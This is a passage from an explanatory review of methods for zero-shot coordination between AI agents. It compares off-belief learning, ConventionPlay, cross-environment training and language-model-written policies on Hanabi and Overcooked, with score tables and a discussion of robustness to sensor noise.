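|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

Agents that play without any conventions score about three points lower in Hanabi and half as much in the light-bulb game. The later levels of off-belief learning recover most of the lost points in Hanabi, because they rebuild conventions in a way that separate runs can reproduce. The method needs a simulator that can start from imagined states, and it guarantees a unique policy only when players take turns. If both players pull a lever at once, off-belief learning reduces to self-play, unless the designer imposes an order on their moves. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also produces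 agents that can't form a new convention during a game.

Both methods protect against a change of partner within one task. Neither trains agents for a new layout or a new goal.

### Learning to recognize a partner's convention

Another approach is to train an agent to expect conventions and identify them. Hammond and colleagues use the same relabelings as Other-Play, but for the opposite purpose. They start with a small set of already trained partners and randomly relabel what the learning agent sees and does, so that each partner appears to follow many different conventions. The agent has to work out which convention its partner is following. This raised Hanabi scores with unfamiliar teammates by up to 17%.

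The partners in that method keep their conventions. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, argue that real partners differ in how far they can adapt, and they build this into training:

1. Train a population by self-play. Each member follows one fixed convention.
2. Pair the members with one another and sort them into conventions according to who scores well with whom.
3. Train a second group of agents, each with partners from more than one convention but not from all of them. These agents can adapt, but only within limits.
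4. Train the final agent with partners from both groups.

The final agent learns to test a partner before it settles. In a matching game with 20 rounds, agents from most other methods gave in to a stubborn partner within one to three rounds. ConventionPlay's agent held out for three to six, in case it could move the partner to a more valuable convention. The table gives normalized scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value. "Best rival" is the highest-scoring of seven other agents in each case, and ConventionPlay's scores are for the version that sorts partners by clustering:

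| Game | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing tools to build an object | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarize the results as a 10–50% gain with adaptive partners and a 0–5% loss with fixed ones. But the loss was larger in the tool game when only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners there, and the best rival scored 81.3. The large gain with adaptive partners in the same game comes from having an agent willing to lead, because two agents that both prefer to follow can wait for each other indefinitely.

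ConventionPlay is robust to partners that vary in flexibility, as long as the training population contains the conventions they use. It is built for one task at a time, and a new task would need a new population.

### Varying the task and keeping the partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* takes almost the reverse approach. The agent trains by ordinary self-play with a single partner, but every episode takes place in a different environment $m$:

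$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J_m(\pi, \pi)\big]$$

The simplest test is a game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and have to reach different green squares. In a fixed layout, one self-play team may learn that the red agent goes up, while another team learns that it goes down. If the squares and starting points move every time, "go up" stops working, and the agents have to look at where the squares are.

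These agents scored 0.931 out of 1 with partners from other runs on the original layout, which they had not trained on. A perfect player that responded to whatever its partner did would score 0.955. The agents also coped with 100 new layouts. A rival method, fictitious co-play, trained an agent with many partners on the fixed layout. That agent handled new partners there better than agents trained by self-play did, but failed when the layout changed slightly.

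It isn't obvious why varied layouts would help with new partners. Agents could learn an arbitrary convention that works in nearly every layout, such as "the red agent takes the northern square," without ever watching their partners. Given the high scores, either the agents did watch their partners or separate runs settled on the same rule.

The agents in this game could also see everything, so they had no reason to develop a private code. Moving the furniture in Alice's room would not help Bob work out whether "on" means cat or dog. Varying the task therefore prepares agents for new layouts, and for new partners when success depends on position and division of labor. The main difficulty is building a generator that produces solvable tasks. The one for Overcooked could produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, and agents trained on them for 3 billion steps. In games with people, they outscored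 agents trained with a population of partners.

### Policies written as code

The coding agents of Chirra and colleagues reach high cross-play scores without any of these techniques. Each agent is a language model with ordinary programming tools and a two-hour limit. It receives a written description of the game and is told to write a policy that will do well with independently written partners. It can test the policy with copies of itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners for testing, but no agent can see how its policy does with partners written in other runs. The agent revises its code based on its own test games and submits the version it expects to coordinate best. The finished program then plays without the language model.

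On the Demo Cook Simple layout of OvercookedV2, policies by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with their own partners and 196 with partners from other runs, against 172 and 36 for ordinary self-play. These are the results for all six layouts, with the score with own partners first and the score with partners from other runs second:

| Layout | Other-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
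| Demo Cook Simple | 149 / 47 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 121 / −9 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 121 / −3 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 175 / −11 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The two Test-Time layouts matter most here because the partners have to agree on a code during play. In one of Fable's policies for Test-Time Wide, the cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's behavior. For instance, standing on the left might mean the first recipe or the second, or the partner might not be signaling at all. After each delivery, the cook raises the probability of explanations that fit the result and lowers the others, weighing evidence the same way as in the unreliable sensor example.

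In one of GPT-6 Astra's policies for Test-Time Simple, the informed agent is the one that adapts. It places markers on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook adds. It keeps a probability for each way the cook might be reading the markers. Before every update, it mixes these probabilities with its starting ones, weighted 85% to 15%, so it never becomes too certain to notice a change in the cook's behavior.

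Attending to observations still lowers a team's score in some layouts. In Grounded Coordination Simple, ordinary self-play teams earned 154 with their own partners, while Fable's policies earned 134. In Hanabi, Fable's policies averaged 20.55 with their own partners, about four points below the best neural networks.

The policies also depend on the kitchen they were written for. Fable's signaling agent in Test-Time Wide stands on particular squares whose row and column numbers are written into its code, so it would probably fail if the counters moved. The language model could write a new policy for the new kitchen, but that would be retraining and wouldn't make the original policy robust.

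The partners may be more alike than they seem, since the language models learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, but both Claude models could name all of them. On a new layout called Pipeline Cook, Fable's policies scored 80 with their own partners and 75 with others, while self-play networks scored 80 and 36.

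### Earlier failures with language models

Evidence from only months earlier pointed the other way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested language models on nine small coordination problems and found that they struggled, although they were told that they would play with independent partners. In the light-bulb game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that either code was arbitrary, then chose "on means cat" as the natural one, while GPT-5.2 chose "on means dog" as natural. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw.

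Telling the models that their partner was a copy of themselves made things worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the remaining games it now always used the light, so the signal carried no information.

The later study used stronger models and let them test and revise their programs, whereas Hayler and colleagues had asked for a finished policy in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues measured the two effects separately. In a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra already beat the best neural-network method in nine of ten environments. Across three models, revision improved cross-play over a single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons. On Demo Cook Simple, it raised GPT-6 Astra's cross-play score from 151 to 191.

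Greater capability doesn't help in every setting. When models chose each action directly in the light-bulb game, Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 to remove the barrier more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same short text of general coordination principles did help. With it, the models consistently chose the safe option and earned 5.

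### The missing test with sensor noise

None of these experiments adds noise to what the agents observe. Some of ConventionPlay's test partners may act erratically, but the agent still sees their actions accurately. The closest evidence comes from the low-information policies, which withstood both missing observations and a heavier body, but those agents had no partners.

There is some reason to expect off-belief learning to handle noise that is present in training. Its level-1 agent bases its beliefs on

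$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) \propto P(\tau) \prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau)$$

An observation that is almost equally likely in every situation multiplies all the probabilities by nearly the same number, so it barely changes the belief.

Grounded behavior can still be more fragile to noise than a convention. Suppose Bob misreads both the bulb and the pet 10% of the time. With their usual partners, agents that use the bulb expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and agents that remove the barrier expect 8 − 5 = 3. If Bob's accuracy falls to 80%, removing the barrier earns only 1, no more than bailing out, while the bulb still earns 6. With strangers, the bulb earns 0 on average at any accuracy. The convention is therefore more robust to noise but less robust to strangers than the grounded policy, even though both teams rely on their observations.

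The coding agents' policies could be even more sensitive. In one of Fable's programs for Test-Time Simple, the agent that knows the recipe identifies it by checking whether a number in its observation is exactly 3. Even slight Gaussian noise in that number would make the check fail almost every time, and the agent would have no recipe to signal. Rounding the number first would fix this for small errors, but the model had no reason to do so, because its instructions concerned unfamiliar partners and its test games had accurate observations.

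### The disagreement over the remedy

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues concluded that the shortfall came from how the environments were designed, not from what the networks could learn. Their main evidence is that the same networks learned to track their partners once the Prediction Game required it. On this view, benchmarks should make observations necessary, as SMACv2 tries to do.

This remedy addresses agents' tendency to ignore observations, but not their use of arbitrary codes. OvercookedV2 already makes observations necessary, and teams trained on it through self-play developed private signals that were misread by partners they hadn't trained with.

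The evidence that the training objective matters is stronger. Chirra and colleagues gave the same language models the same kitchens and changed only the goal. When the goal was the highest self-play score, stronger models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Stronger models coordinated better across runs when the goal was to do well with strangers.

Chirra and colleagues also tested a small change to ordinary training, giving IPPO networks a stronger incentive to keep their actions random while learning. In Hanabi, this raised the cross-play score from 15.63 to 24.43, while the self-play score barely moved, from 24.53 to 24.48. Agents can therefore become robust to a new partner with almost no loss in self-play, at least when that partner comes from another run of the same method.

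But those networks did no better with partners from outside the method. They scored only 4.41 with a bot that follows the H-group conventions, a published system that many human Hanabi players use, while level-4 agents from off-belief learning scored 5.19. Sriraman and colleagues object to convention-free methods because people settle on conventions through their own history and context, so an agent that avoids conventions may be avoiding the ones its partners use.

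If the partners' convention is written down, an agent can learn it. Fable's policies scored 14.87 with the H-group bot when they had no guide, and 20.25 when the model could read the H-group's rules. Access to the rules slightly lowered their average score with two other bots, trained on human games, from 19.34 to 18.17.

Chirra and colleagues then combined the approaches. They trained a neural network by self-play and penalized it whenever its actions differed from those of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the H-group rules. The network scored 24.28 with its own partner, 24.14 with partners from other runs and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games. With the H-group bot it scored 21.97, slightly more than the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself.
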